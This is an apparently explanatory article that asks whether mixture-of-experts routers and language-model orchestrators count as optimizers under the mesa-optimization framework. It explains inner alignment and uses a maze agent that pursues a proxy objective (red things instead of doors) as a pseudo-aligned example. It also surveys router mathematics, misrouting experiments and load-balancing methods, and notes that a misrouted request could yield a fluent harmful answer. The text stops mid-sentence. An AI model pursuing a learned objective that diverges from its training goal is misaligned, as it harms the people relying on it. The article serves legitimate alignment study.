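# Mixture-of-experts routers and language-model orchestrators: which controllers optimize, and whether inner alignment applies to them

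## Optimizers, controllers and the inner alignment problem

Many AI systems split their work among specialists, and a controller assigns each piece to a specialist. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the controller is a small learned layer inside a neural network, and the specialists are subnetworks called experts. In an agent system, the controller is a language model called the orchestrator, and the specialists are other models and software tools. Both controllers route work, but they may or may not pursue an objective in doing so. This distinction matters for the AI safety problem of inner alignment, which is that training may produce a system that searches for ways to reach a goal, and that goal may differ from the one the training rewarded.

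### One request, two controllers

When a user asks a language model to plan five nut-free weekday dinners for a family of four for under £60 and write the shopping list, the model first cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes a numerical representation of each token through a stack of layers. In an MoE layer, as Herbst, Wermter and Lee explain in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), a router uses that representation to compute a score for each expert and picks a few experts by their scores. Only those experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a weight that also comes from the scores. The next layer does the same with its own router and experts. According to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 such layers with 128 experts in each, of which 8 are active for any token. If the dinner request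 is 25 tokens long, reading it takes 1,200 routing choices, none of which concerns the dinner plan as a whole. There is also no expert for nutrition or household budgets. Herbst and colleagues labeled hundreds of experts automatically and found narrow operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Researchers still dispute what experts specialize in, and Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found single experts that serve several subject domains.

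An orchestrator handles the same request by delegating tasks in written instructions. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a strategy, saves the plan to memory and creates subagents, each a separate model instance with its own task. For the dinners, one subagent might collect nut-free recipes while another looks up supermarket prices. The subagents search in parallel and report back. The lead agent combines their findings, then either sends out more subagents, perhaps with a revised strategy, or ends the research and passes everything to a final agent that adds citations. The job may involve a handful of delegations, each a paragraph of instructions that a person could read.

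The Xataka article *Google tiene una idea para que programar con IA gaste menos* compared the Orchestrator in Antigravity, Google's programming environment, to an MoE model because both use only the part of the system that a given step needs. In Antigravity, a stronger model plans, a cheaper one carries out the plan, and the stronger model takes over again when the cheaper one gets stuck. The comparison holds for routing. But a token router outputs a list of scores within a single pass through a network, whereas an orchestrator reads the results of its earlier choices before it makes the next one, and this difference matters a good deal to whether a controller optimizes.

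### What counts as an optimizer

Most of this discussion starts from the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, policies, plans, strategies or the like) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, qualifies because it moves through possible settings of a network's weights and improves them by a measured score. Planning algorithms also qualify, since they search through possible plans.

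A bottle cap reliably keeps water in, but it is not an optimizer because nothing in it compares one option with another. Its designer did the optimizing before the cap existed, by searching through possible ways of closing a bottle. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues say that training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but that the classifier generally performs no optimization when it labels a picture.

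The example comes from Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, though Filan credits it to the alignment researcher Abram Demski. Filan was arguing against definitions of optimization based only on outcomes. Under these definitions, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. The cap meets this standard. It could be excluded because it is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer, so Filan added an example that avoids this objection, his own liver. A liver is hard to describe, and he could earn nothing without it, so it raises his bank balance about as much as any liver could. But it doesn't optimize his bank balance. It detoxifies metabolites and synthesizes proteins, and evolution explains why a working liver and an income tend to go together.

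Filan also had a practical reason for looking inside a program. A developer would like to inspect it for an optimizer before running it, and a behavioral definition requires running it. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) might select a network that does well in some environment and, unknown to the developer, chooses its actions through its own internal search, using a criterion that has so far agreed with the reward. Good results in that environment would not reveal the search.

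However, nobody has turned this idea into a usable test. In a later review of his essay, Filan wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, no definition had appeared that would let people determine whether a system is an optimizer by checking its mechanics. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that the term has no general and precise definition, and that the opacity of neural networks makes the judgment even harder. The definition therefore gives a fairly firm answer for controllers that choose through readable code, but for those that choose through billions of weights, investigators can use it only to decide what to look for and still have to search for it.

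### Base objective and mesa-objective

Hubinger and colleagues give separate names to the two optimizers involved when training produces a network that is itself an optimizer. The *base optimizer* is the process that searches through possible systems, usually some form of gradient descent, and the *base objective* is the criterion it uses to select among them, such as expected reward. A *mesa-optimizer* is a system that the base optimizer finds and that runs its own optimization ("mesa", from the Greek for "below", is the opposite of "meta"). Its *mesa-objective* is the criterion it uses to select among its possible outputs. Programmers specify only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever criterion the base optimizer found that performed well in training.

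*Outer alignment* is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intend, and *inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. "Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates the difference with biological evolution, though only as an evocative analogy. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness and produced human brains, which plan. A person who plans a life without children may be succeeding by their own criteria while doing badly on reproductive fitness.

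Two lines of mathematics show where the inner gap comes from:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big)$$

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, π for a policy (a rule that gives an action for each situation), and 𝔼 for the expected value. The upper line describes training, which picks the parameters whose policy does best by the base objective. The lower line describes the mesa-optimizer, which, given its parameters, adopts the policy that does best by its mesa-objective. This is an idealization, since a real system would only approximate the best policy. The mesa-objective does not appear in the upper line. Training scores only the policy, so two networks with different mesa-objectives and the same behavior get the same score.

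"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates this with an agent trained to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective is 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise, so a mesa-objective of reaching doors and one of reaching red things both fit the training perfectly. In a new maze where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors, an agent that seeks doors still goes to a door, and the paper calls it *robustly aligned*. One that seeks red things is *pseudo-aligned*, because it navigates just as competently but goes to a red object instead. The agent might also fail to navigate at all, which is a more familiar and less worrying kind of failure.

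How likely training is to find a mesa-optimizer in the first place depends partly on how varied the task is. Simple rules give perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a network that learns the game has no use for a search. For more varied tasks Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the set of candidates. Let P be the amount that training can spend, N the number of task instances that each need a completely different policy, x the amount that the learned system can itself spend on the instance in front of it, and f(x) what training must pay to find a system capable of that. Each instance then receives

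$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x,$$

because training has to spread its remaining effort over all N instances, while the system's own search goes entirely into the current one. To see the effect, take invented values: P = 1,000 and f(x) = 20x, so that x can be at most 50. With 10 instances, a system without any search receives 100 bits per instance and a system with the most search possible receives 50. With 100 instances the figures are 10 and 50, and search wins. The authors admit that the assumptions are questionable. Still, the model gives a reason not to expect the same answer for every controller, since a part that repeats one narrow operation gains less from an internal search than a part that meets a new problem with every request.

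In deep learning, Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for the neural network itself, in so far as it implements an optimization process, and they warn that the term does not mean "subsystem" or "subagent". The warning matters here because MoE models and agent systems contain many subsystems, and engineers use the word "subagent" for a model instance that an orchestrator sets to work. Such an instance is not a mesa-optimizer merely because it sits below an orchestrator, nor is an expert merely because it sits below a router. A base optimizer has to find the system by searching through candidates, and giving the system a task is not enough. Hubinger and colleagues do add that they were thinking of base optimizers as plain algorithms, and that some of their considerations would still apply if an intelligent agent chose to create a subagent.

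### Selection and control

A system can also steer toward a result without comparing alternatives. In *Selection vs Control*, a direct response to the work on mesa-optimizers, Demski argues that the word "optimizer" covers two clusters of things. His example of *selection* is simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly constructs a candidate and gets feedback on its quality, then outputs a single choice. It can try any candidate, earlier trials do not change the quality of later ones, and only the final output counts. His example of *control* is a heat-seeking missile. The missile flies only one path, each correction affects which corrections remain possible, and it cannot try other paths to see how they would have turned out. A thermostat is a simpler example of control, since it senses the temperature and acts when the reading is off.

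Demski arranged several familiar things by how much they resemble an agent. The table sets his remarks on each beside the strict definition.

| Case | Responds to feedback | Represents a target | Searches over options | Optimizer in the strict sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Usually, as a set temperature | No | No |
| Plant | Yes | Not apparently | No | No |
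| Guided missile | Yes | Yes, in a simple model of the world | Probably not; it follows formulas | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row meets the definition of Hubinger and colleagues. Demski noted that this definition includes selection but excludes control. He did not think this was obviously right, because a control process might optimize powerfully for the wrong thing without any internal search. In the comments, a co-author of the 2019 paper endorsed the distinction and defended the restriction, arguing that a selector given a very different input will still pick something that scores well on its objective, whereas a control process seems more likely to just stop working. The co-author had "fairly low confidence" in this argument.

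A controller can also work well without search. Another commenter gave the example of a hot tub at 60°F that should be at 102°F. No pattern of switching the heater on and off will beat leaving it on until the water is warm enough. Search is useful when nobody has worked out the right response beforehand.

A control process can contain a selection process. A chess program has to play each game well and cannot take back a move, so over a game it is a control process, but it chooses each move by examining many candidates. Demski observed that the best known way to build a powerful control process is to put a search inside it. He also suggested that "selection" and "control" may describe kinds of analysis better than kinds of object. (His "control" is a way of optimizing. A controller, in the sense of the part that hands out work, might operate by selection, control, both or neither.) An orchestrator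 that delegates, reads the reply and delegates again looks like a control process from the outside, but this does not show whether it also selects.

### Three questions for every case

The definitions lead to three questions that apply to every controller, from the token router to the scaffold (the code, prompts, memory and tools around a language model).

To compare options against an objective, a controller needs more than one candidate and a criterion that ranks them. This can be a matter of degree, since Demski counted even a filter, which accepts some items and rejects others in one pass, as a basic and rather weak form of selection.

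A controller's objective can be in code, in a prompt or in weights. Anyone with access can read and change an objective in code. A prompt is just as readable, but its effect depends on the model that processes it. An objective in weights is the hard case because there is no reliable method for reading it.

A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that a base optimizer found, so a controller can optimize without being one if a person wrote the part that optimizes. The strongest chess engines that Hubinger and colleagues considered in 2019, for example, compared options against an objective using a search that programmers had written, although the heuristics guiding the search came from training.

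## The router inside a mixture-of-experts model

A token router's whole decision can be written in a few lines of arithmetic, so anyone can check directly whether the router meets the strict definition of an optimizer.

### One routing step

When a token reaches an MoE layer, the model represents it as a hidden vector x, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and whatever the earlier layers have worked out about its context. The router is a matrix W with one row for each expert, sometimes with a constant b added. It computes the scores s = Wx + b, so an expert scores high when its row points in much the same direction as the hidden vector. According to Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, this single linear step is the standard design in modern open-weight models. The rest of the routing step is

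$$S = \text{TopK}(s, k), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}, \qquad h = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(x).$$

S, also called the route, is the set of the k experts with the highest scores. The middle formula, a softmax, turns their scores into gate weights that add up to 1. E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and h is the output of the layer.

If four experts have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and k is 2, the router selects experts 1 and 2. Since e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^1.0 is about 2.72, their gate weights are 7.39/10.11 and 2.72/10.11, or about 0.73 and 0.27. The layer outputs 0.73 times expert 1's output plus 0.27 times expert 2's. Experts 3 and 4 do not run, so neither contributes to the output, even though expert 3 scored only 0.5 below expert 2. Some models apply the softmax to all the experts' scores before selecting the top k. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde,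 2026) describes the step this way. The same two experts would then run, with weights of about 0.61 and 0.22.

To save computation, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters on each token. Each layer has 128 experts, and there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose the 8 that run. The router scores each expert separately and picks the eight with the highest scores, so its choice doesn't account for whether two experts work well together.

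### What the gradient reaches

Gradient descent trains the router together with the rest of the model. The main quantity it lowers is the cross-entropy C, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Yoon and colleagues derive how C changes with the score of expert j:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \mathbf{1}\{j \in S\}\; g_j \left( \nabla_h C \cdot \big(E_j(x) - h\big) \right)$$

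The vector ∇C points in the direction of change in the layer's output that would raise the loss, and E_j(x) − h is the difference between expert j's output and the mixture. If their product is negative, a larger share for expert j would lower the loss, so gradient descent raises expert j's score. The gate weight g_j scales this change. The indicator term at the front is 1 if expert j ran and 0 if it did not, so an expert that did not run gets no correction from this token.

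In the example with four experts, E₁ − h equals 0.27(E₁ − E₂), and E₂ − h equals −0.73(E₁ − E₂). Once multiplied by the gate weights, the two gradients have opposite signs and the same size, about 0.20 times a common quantity. The gradient from this token can therefore shift weight between experts 1 and 2, but it cannot show that expert 3 would have led to a better prediction, because the model never computed expert 3's output.

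This does not exclude expert 3 forever. Other tokens go to it and change its row of the matrix, hidden vectors shift as the earlier layers learn, and expert 2's score may eventually fall below 0.5. Balancing losses, which penalize uneven use of the experts, also change the scores of experts that did not run, but they respond to how much traffic each expert gets, not to how well it would have done. Yoon and colleagues call this missing information a "counterfactual blind spot". They also think it explains why routing settles early in training and changes little afterwards, because the gradient refines an established pattern but does not point to a different one.

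Other training methods reduce the blind spot. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) contrasts the usual method with a "straight-through" one, which selects the top experts as normal but computes the gradient as if no selection had taken place, so every expert's routing weight gets a signal. *ProbMoE* (2026) describes a version of this called DenseMixer. It needs the output of every expert during training, which gives up much of the computation MoE models are meant to save, but routing after training works exactly as before. An older approach, reviewed in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing* (2023), samples an expert and uses the negative of the model's loss as a reward, so training favors choices that led to low loss. These methods differ in what the base optimizer measures, but none lets the router try out experts before it chooses.

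### Comparing the chosen route with its alternatives

The blind spot does harm only if some of the routes that training ignores are better than the ones it uses. Yoon and colleagues tested this in four open-weight models by running the ignored routes. Each model solved problems from Level 5 of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and the researchers kept one verified correct solution per problem. At each token of a solution, they took the 32 highest-scoring experts in one layer, added random noise to the scores and selected the top k again. They did this 32 times. Each draw gave an alternative route with the same number of experts as the standard one, and so the same amount of computation. They then substituted each route at that one token and layer, ran the rest of the model unchanged, and recorded the probability of the next token in the correct solution.

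They sorted the tokens by the average of this probability over the alternative routes. A token counts as confident if the average is above 0.9, ambiguous if it is above 0.5 and at most 0.9, and fragile if it is 0.5 or less. For the final layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 100 problems, they found the following:

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
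| Standard route was the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard route was among the best ten | 80.5% | 26.5% | 36.7% |
| Probability under the standard route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability under the best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 0.2 | 11.0 | 20.4 |

A route picked at random from the 33 would be the best one about 3% of the time. On confident tokens, the standard route is best far more often than that, but practically any route leads to the right token. On fragile tokens, where the choice matters, the standard route is best only 0.8% of the time, and the best alternative raises the probability of the right token by 20.4 points.

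The 0.8% is oddly below the 3% that choosing at random would give, yet the standard route is among the best ten slightly more often than the 30% expected by chance. One possible explanation is that the alternatives are noisy variations on the standard route, so their results probably scatter on both sides of it. The best and worst routes will then usually be variations, and the standard route will rarely come first even if it is a reasonable choice. The low figure therefore fits better with scores that carry little information about route quality than with scores that favor worse routes.

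The gap on fragile tokens also appears in earlier layers of the same model, at 11.4 points in the first layer and 12.8 in a middle one. It is about 19 points on problems from AIME and HMMT, two mathematics competitions, and 21.2 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The other three models show it as well:

| Model | Parameters, total / active | Experts per layer, total / selected | Standard route best on fragile tokens | Gain from the best route |
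|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5B / 3.3B | 128 / 8 | 0.8% | 20.4 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21B / 3.6B | 32 / 4 | 1.8% | 11.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16B / 2.4B | 64 / 6, plus 2 that always run | 0.6% | 24.9 points |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7B / 1.3B | 64 / 8 | 6.4% | 20.8 points |

OLMoE is a partial exception because its standard route beats chance even on fragile tokens. DeepSeek-V2-Lite differs in the other direction, since its standard route comes first on only 4.6% of confident tokens.

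These gains overstate what a better router could achieve. They were measured by comparing one route with the best of 32 draws, picked after the answer was known. The best of many noisy draws will beat a typical draw even if nothing in the input could have predicted the winner. The "right" token may also have been a lucky sample, as Yoon and colleagues acknowledge. If a solution could reasonably have continued in several ways, 40% may be a sensible probability for the continuation that occurred. Yoon and colleagues looked only at correct solutions, so their results do not show which routes would rescue a solution that was going wrong. They also changed one layer at a time, so it is unclear whether improvements in several layers would add up or cancel out.

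Yoon and colleagues ran a fairer test of whether a router can learn to pick better routes before the answer is known. They retrained only the final-layer router of Qwen3-30B-A3B and of GPT-OSS-20B, less than 0.001% of the parameters, using a little over 2,000 correct solutions for each model. Wherever the model's loss on a token was above a threshold, they sampled and ran alternative routes. If the best alternative had a lower loss than the current route, the update raised the scores of the experts found only in the better route and lowered the scores of those found only in the current one.

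They then gave the models 60 AIME problems and 30 HMMT problems, with 160 attempts at each, and estimated pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. For both models, the retrained router had a higher pass@K at most values of K, but the gains were small and the 95% confidence bands were separate at only some values. The bands account for randomness in the attempts but not for the choice of the 90 problems, so they understate the uncertainty. Yoon and colleagues present the result as a minimal existence check, not as a method for improving routers.

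Their follow-up measurements are mixed too. On the original model's solutions, the retrained router picked the best route for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%, but the average probability of the right token in that group fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. The group changed slightly, so the two averages do not cover exactly the same tokens. Better routes seem to exist inside the frozen models, and a router can learn to find some of them, but it is much less clear how much they help.

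### What the scores respond to

A high router score means roughly that the new token resembles the ones that shaped the expert, even if the scores are poor predictions of which expert will help on a hard token. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) derive this from the gradient in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*. Under the language-modeling loss, each update to an expert's row of the router is a multiple of the hidden vector of a token that went to that expert, so over training the row becomes a weighted sum of those vectors. The expert's own input weights accumulate the same vectors with different coefficients. They also found that higher router scores go with stronger activity inside the selected expert in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

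They also built a router with no learned weights. It keeps a running average of the hidden vectors each expert has received and sends each new token to the experts whose averages are closest to it, with an adjustment to keep the load even. In a model with a billion parameters, this router spread the load more evenly than the alternatives they tried, but perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose modestly. Much of the information in a learned router is therefore a record of which tokens went to which experts.

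In *Self-Routing*, Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) removed even the averages and used 8 of the 768 numbers in the hidden vector as the scores. Their model had 12 layers with 8 experts each. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it reached a perplexity of 18.9, against 19.3 with an ordinary learned router and 20.1 with a random router that was never trained. When the scores were fresh random numbers on every pass, perplexity rose to 35.0, worse than the 31.6 of a model without experts. Routing has to depend on the token, but apparently the router doesn't have to learn anything. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) had earlier reported that routers frozen at their random starting values do almost as well as trained ones, and suggested that the embedding layers adapt to the frozen router. A network can evidently learn to arrange its hidden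 vectors so that an arbitrary matrix sends tokens to useful experts. All these models are small, though, and Mohamud and colleagues do not claim that learned routers are unnecessary in general.

The same idea bears on the dispute about what experts specialize in. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that a linear router must give similar scores to similar hidden vectors. On their account, specialization comes from how the network organizes its representations, and there is no particular reason for that organization to match human categories.

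Some experts do specialize in recognizable kinds of text. Herbst and colleagues found experts for chemical suffixes such as "-amine", for conjunctions such as "and" and "or", for patent and legal text, and for the provinces and districts of Iran. In most cases, a second model could use an expert's label to recognize which passages the expert was active on. The token itself seems to affect routing most in the early layers. Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and into a piece of code. In gpt-oss-20b, the first layer used many of the same experts for both, while later layers overlapped less.

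Experts also specialize by subject matter, but this specialization is clearer in individual neurons than in whole experts. Zhou and colleagues ranked the neurons inside the experts by how much they contribute to the output on texts from a given domain, such as medicine or code. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58–74% between two samples from the same domain and by only 15–24% between domains. The neurons specific to a domain are spread unevenly across experts that also serve other domains. Between 13% and 23% of experts held most of them, and the router sent those experts a larger share of that domain's tokens than of other tokens. This would explain why some researchers find domain experts and others find none.

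Lasy and colleagues conclude instead that each expert handles a mix of largely unrelated things. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into interpretable features, and took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select a given expert. If each expert had one coherent specialty, its 20 features should fall into a single cluster of meaning. In gpt-oss-20b they fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with about 16.6 for randomly assigned features. One proposed reason for the mix is that unrelated features seldom occur together, so they interfere with each other less when they share an expert.

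This result and that of Herbst and colleagues can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because the two groups measured different things in the same model, OLMoE-1B-7B. Herbst and colleagues labeled each expert from the 20 passages in which it contributed most to the output, whereas Lasy and colleagues looked at what gets a token sent to the expert. An expert could easily contribute most on one kind of text and still receive tokens from many other kinds.

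Some patterns have no obvious interpretation. Wang and colleagues took solutions to 30 competition problems by many different reasoning models and compared the experts they activated in three MoE models. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same share as one model's solutions to different problems. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model read them, and the patterns diverged only once it began to write an answer.

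All the accounts in this dispute, whether they favor tokens, syntax, subjects or bundles of features, describe the router as responding to the current hidden vector rather than steering toward a result.

### Why picking the top scores is not a search for an outcome

There is a formal sense in which the router does optimize. Its selection rule is equivalent to

$$S = \arg\max_{|S'| = k} \sum_{i \in S'} s_i,$$

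which has a space of candidates (all sets S′ of k experts) and a criterion that ranks them. Read very literally, this might satisfy the definition that Hubinger and colleagues gave.

If choosing the highest-scoring option were enough to make the router an optimizer, every function would be one, because any function f can be described as choosing the output y that maximizes −|y − f(x)|. Even an image classifier would count, since it picks the label with the highest score. A chess program differs because it applies its criterion to the positions its moves would lead to. The router ranks its scores before any expert in the layer has run, so it has no results to compare.

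Yoon and colleagues did carry out a search. They ran 33 routes, compared the results and identified the best. Their retraining procedure did much the same, using a measured loss as the criterion. But the researchers' code performed that search, and the resulting router still multiplied a vector by a matrix and kept the largest scores.

One could object that the scores are a kind of compressed forecast, since training raises an expert's score when more of that expert would have lowered the loss. A system that picks the option with the highest predicted value seems closer to an optimizer than one that sorts arbitrary numbers. On confident tokens, Qwen's standard route came first about 17 times as often as expected by chance, but this result is easy to overrate because nearly all routes do well on those tokens.

 

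The objection still has some force, and one could call the router a very weak selector, like Demski's filter. But a useful forecast would have to rank the experts that did not run, and standard training leaves out those comparisons. On fragile tokens, the scores contain almost no information about which route is best. In the models with a frozen random router, the matrix cannot contain a learned forecast, yet routing works about as well as with a trained router. Whatever those models learned about routing is in the layers that produce the hidden vector.

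This conclusion does not require interpreting the router's weights, which is unusual for a trained component. The router performs one matrix multiplication and a sort, which cannot search through consequences whatever numbers the matrix contains. Programmers wrote the selection rule, and gradient descent found the numbers by optimizing an objective that is in the training loss, not in the router. Yoon and colleagues call the router "misaligned" on hard tokens, by which they mean that its ranking of routes does not match their quality. This is not inner misalignment, because the router has no mesa-objective.

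### The network around the router

A critic could accept all this and still object that the candidate for a mesa-optimizer is the whole network, not the router. A network can search even if none of its parts does, just as a chess program searches although no single instruction in it does. An MoE model might carry out a search that is spread over its attention layers, its experts and 48 rounds of routing, or over the text it writes while it reasons. The routers would then be part of the mechanism that carries out the search.

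The reply is correct, and nothing in the research on routing rules the possibility out, but that does not make the router a likely place for the objective. A dense model, which has no router, raises the same question. If an MoE model did have an objective somewhere in its layers, those layers would shape the hidden vectors, which would determine the routes. This dependence is easy to see in the Self-Routing models, where the earlier layers write the scores directly. Someone looking for a mesa-objective in an MoE model therefore faces the same problem as with any other large network. Records of which experts ran might help, but Wang and colleagues found that routing on the prompt does not predict routing during the answer, so an investigator would need the record of the whole answer.

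A router can also generalize badly without having any objective. Its rows reflect the tokens it was trained on, but it still sends an unfamiliar token to the highest-scoring experts, however poor the match. When Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the tokens in ordinary text, the routers' probabilities were spread more evenly across experts.

The consequences could be serious if a model relies on a few experts to recognize dangerous requests. A request in an unusual format might produce a hidden vector for which the router gives those experts low scores, and the model might then give a fluent and harmful answer. From the outside, this would look like the maze agent that navigates competently to the wrong object. But the router would not have been seeking a harmful answer, and developers could treat the failure as a robustness problem by retraining the router on such formats or changing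 how the earlier layers represent them.

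## Load balancing as an optimization problem

Engineers who train MoE models have to spread a whole batch of tokens over the experts, and several of their methods formulate this as an explicit optimization problem, although the token router itself does not search for good outcomes.

If nothing corrects it, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Han and Zhong (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, describe a cycle in which the experts that receive more tokens get more training and improve, so the router sends them still more tokens and the others barely learn. Researchers call the extreme case routing collapse. Imbalance also wastes hardware, because large models keep their experts on different processors and a layer has to wait for the busiest one. Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues point out in *BASE Layers* (2021)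 that the busiest processor may also run out of memory.

A crude remedy is to cap the number of tokens each expert can take, which limits the damage from imbalance but does not distribute the tokens any better. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) sets the cap by dividing the tokens in a batch equally among the experts and multiplying by a capacity factor, such as 1.25. Tokens over the cap skip the experts and go on to the next layer unchanged. A higher factor drops fewer tokens but leaves more of the reserved computation unused. With a factor of 2, which *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) describes as common, at least half the capacity is idle.

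### Four tokens and two experts

Suppose a layer has two experts with room for two tokens each, every token goes to one expert, and the router gives these scores:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Cost of moving from expert 1 to expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 1 | 4 | Already at expert 2 |

If every token goes to its highest-scoring expert, the total score is 16, but expert 1 has three tokens and room for two. Moving the third token to expert 2 reduces the total to 15.5, the highest of the six possible balanced assignments. The second token has a higher score for expert 2 than the third does, but moving it would reduce the total more. The best assignment depends on the differences between each token's scores, and on all the tokens at once.

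### A penalty in the training loss

Fedus and colleagues keep the usual routing rule and add a penalty, or auxiliary loss, to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of the batch's tokens sent to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router's softmax gives to expert i. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty, and Fedus and colleagues used 0.01. Before multiplying by α, the penalty is 1 under perfect balance and about 1.10 in the example, where the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the average probabilities are about 0.60 and 0.40.

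Gradient descent cannot work on the shares directly, because they change only in jumps, when a token switches experts. It works on the probabilities instead, and the shares determine how hard it pushes each one down. The gradient that Yoon and colleagues derive for this loss implies that, with two experts, the push on a token is proportional to the product of its two probabilities. That product is largest when the router is nearly undecided, so the push on the third token is about 13 times as strong as on the first. The penalty therefore acts mostly on the tokens closest to switching experts, although it does not compute an assignment.

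Choosing α is difficult. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, tried values between 0 and 0.01. Low values led to routing collapse, while high values kept the load even but made the model noticeably worse, because the penalty's gradient interfered with the gradient for predicting the next token. The penalty also doesn't guarantee balance. Fedus and colleagues typically dropped fewer than 1% of tokens, but Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, report that some experts can exceed their capacity by 20–40% when each token picks its own experts.

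### Solving the assignment

BASE layers do without a penalty and solve the assignment problem itself. For T tokens and E experts, Lewis and colleagues look for the assignment a that achieves

$$\max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t \cdot w_{a_t} \quad \text{with exactly } T/E \text{ tokens for each expert.}$$

Here h_t is the hidden vector of token t and w is an expert's learned row, so the sum is the total score. The solver is an auction algorithm, which raises the price of places with too many bidders until every bidder has a place. Solving for all tokens at once would take too long, so each processor solves a smaller problem. The tokens on one processor usually come from the same text and would compete for the same experts, so the program first shuffles them randomly between processors.

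The scores still come from gradient descent, as in an ordinary router. After about two and a half days of training on 128 processors, a BASE model did about as well as a conventional MoE model with an auxiliary loss and better than a Switch model. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) compares balanced assignment with three other methods, including the auxiliary loss and the bias update described below, and notes that only balanced assignment strictly enforces equal loads.

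This solver is too slow to be attractive for a model with dozens of MoE layers, and it cannot be used when the model writes text, because a token's place in the best assignment depends on the other tokens, including later ones that do not exist yet. Lewis and colleagues therefore send each token to its highest-scoring expert at test time. They found that the load stayed reasonably balanced anyway.

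### Choosing tokens for each expert

Zhou, Lei and colleagues select tokens for each expert instead of experts for each token. Their layer computes the usual softmax probabilities for each token, then gives each expert the k tokens with the highest probabilities for it. They set k to nc/e, where n is the number of tokens, e the number of experts and c the average number of experts per token. Every expert gets exactly k tokens, so the load is balanced by construction.

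With c = 1, this method also finds the best assignment in the example, because with only two experts, the tokens with the highest probabilities for one have the lowest for the other. With more experts, however, several may receive the same token while another token goes to none. Zhou, Lei and colleagues consider the variable number of experts per token an advantage, since a model could use more computation on some tokens than on others. Their method reached the same perplexity as conventional routing with two experts per token in less than half as many training steps. They also tried limiting the number of experts per token, which required solving a linear program with up to 100 iterations of an algorithm.

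Under expert choice, whether an expert receives a token depends on which later tokens compete for the same places. Routing can therefore leak information about the text the model is supposed to predict, a flaw that is easy to miss in training results. Wang, Gao and colleagues calculate that a model with nine MoE layers and 16 experts per layer, two of them active on average, could leak more than 50 bits per token, when about 15 bits are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 32,000. When they made each expert choose from groups of only 512 tokens, the training loss fell abnormally, by about 10%, and shuffling the tokens between groups removed the drop. The model had apparently learned to use the leak, which would not help it write new text.

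### A bias that works like a price

Wang, Gao and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, proposed a method that needs neither a solver nor a penalty. They add a bias b_i to each expert's score when the router selects the top k, but leave it out of the gate weights. After every training batch, the program counts the tokens c_i that each expert received and updates the bias:

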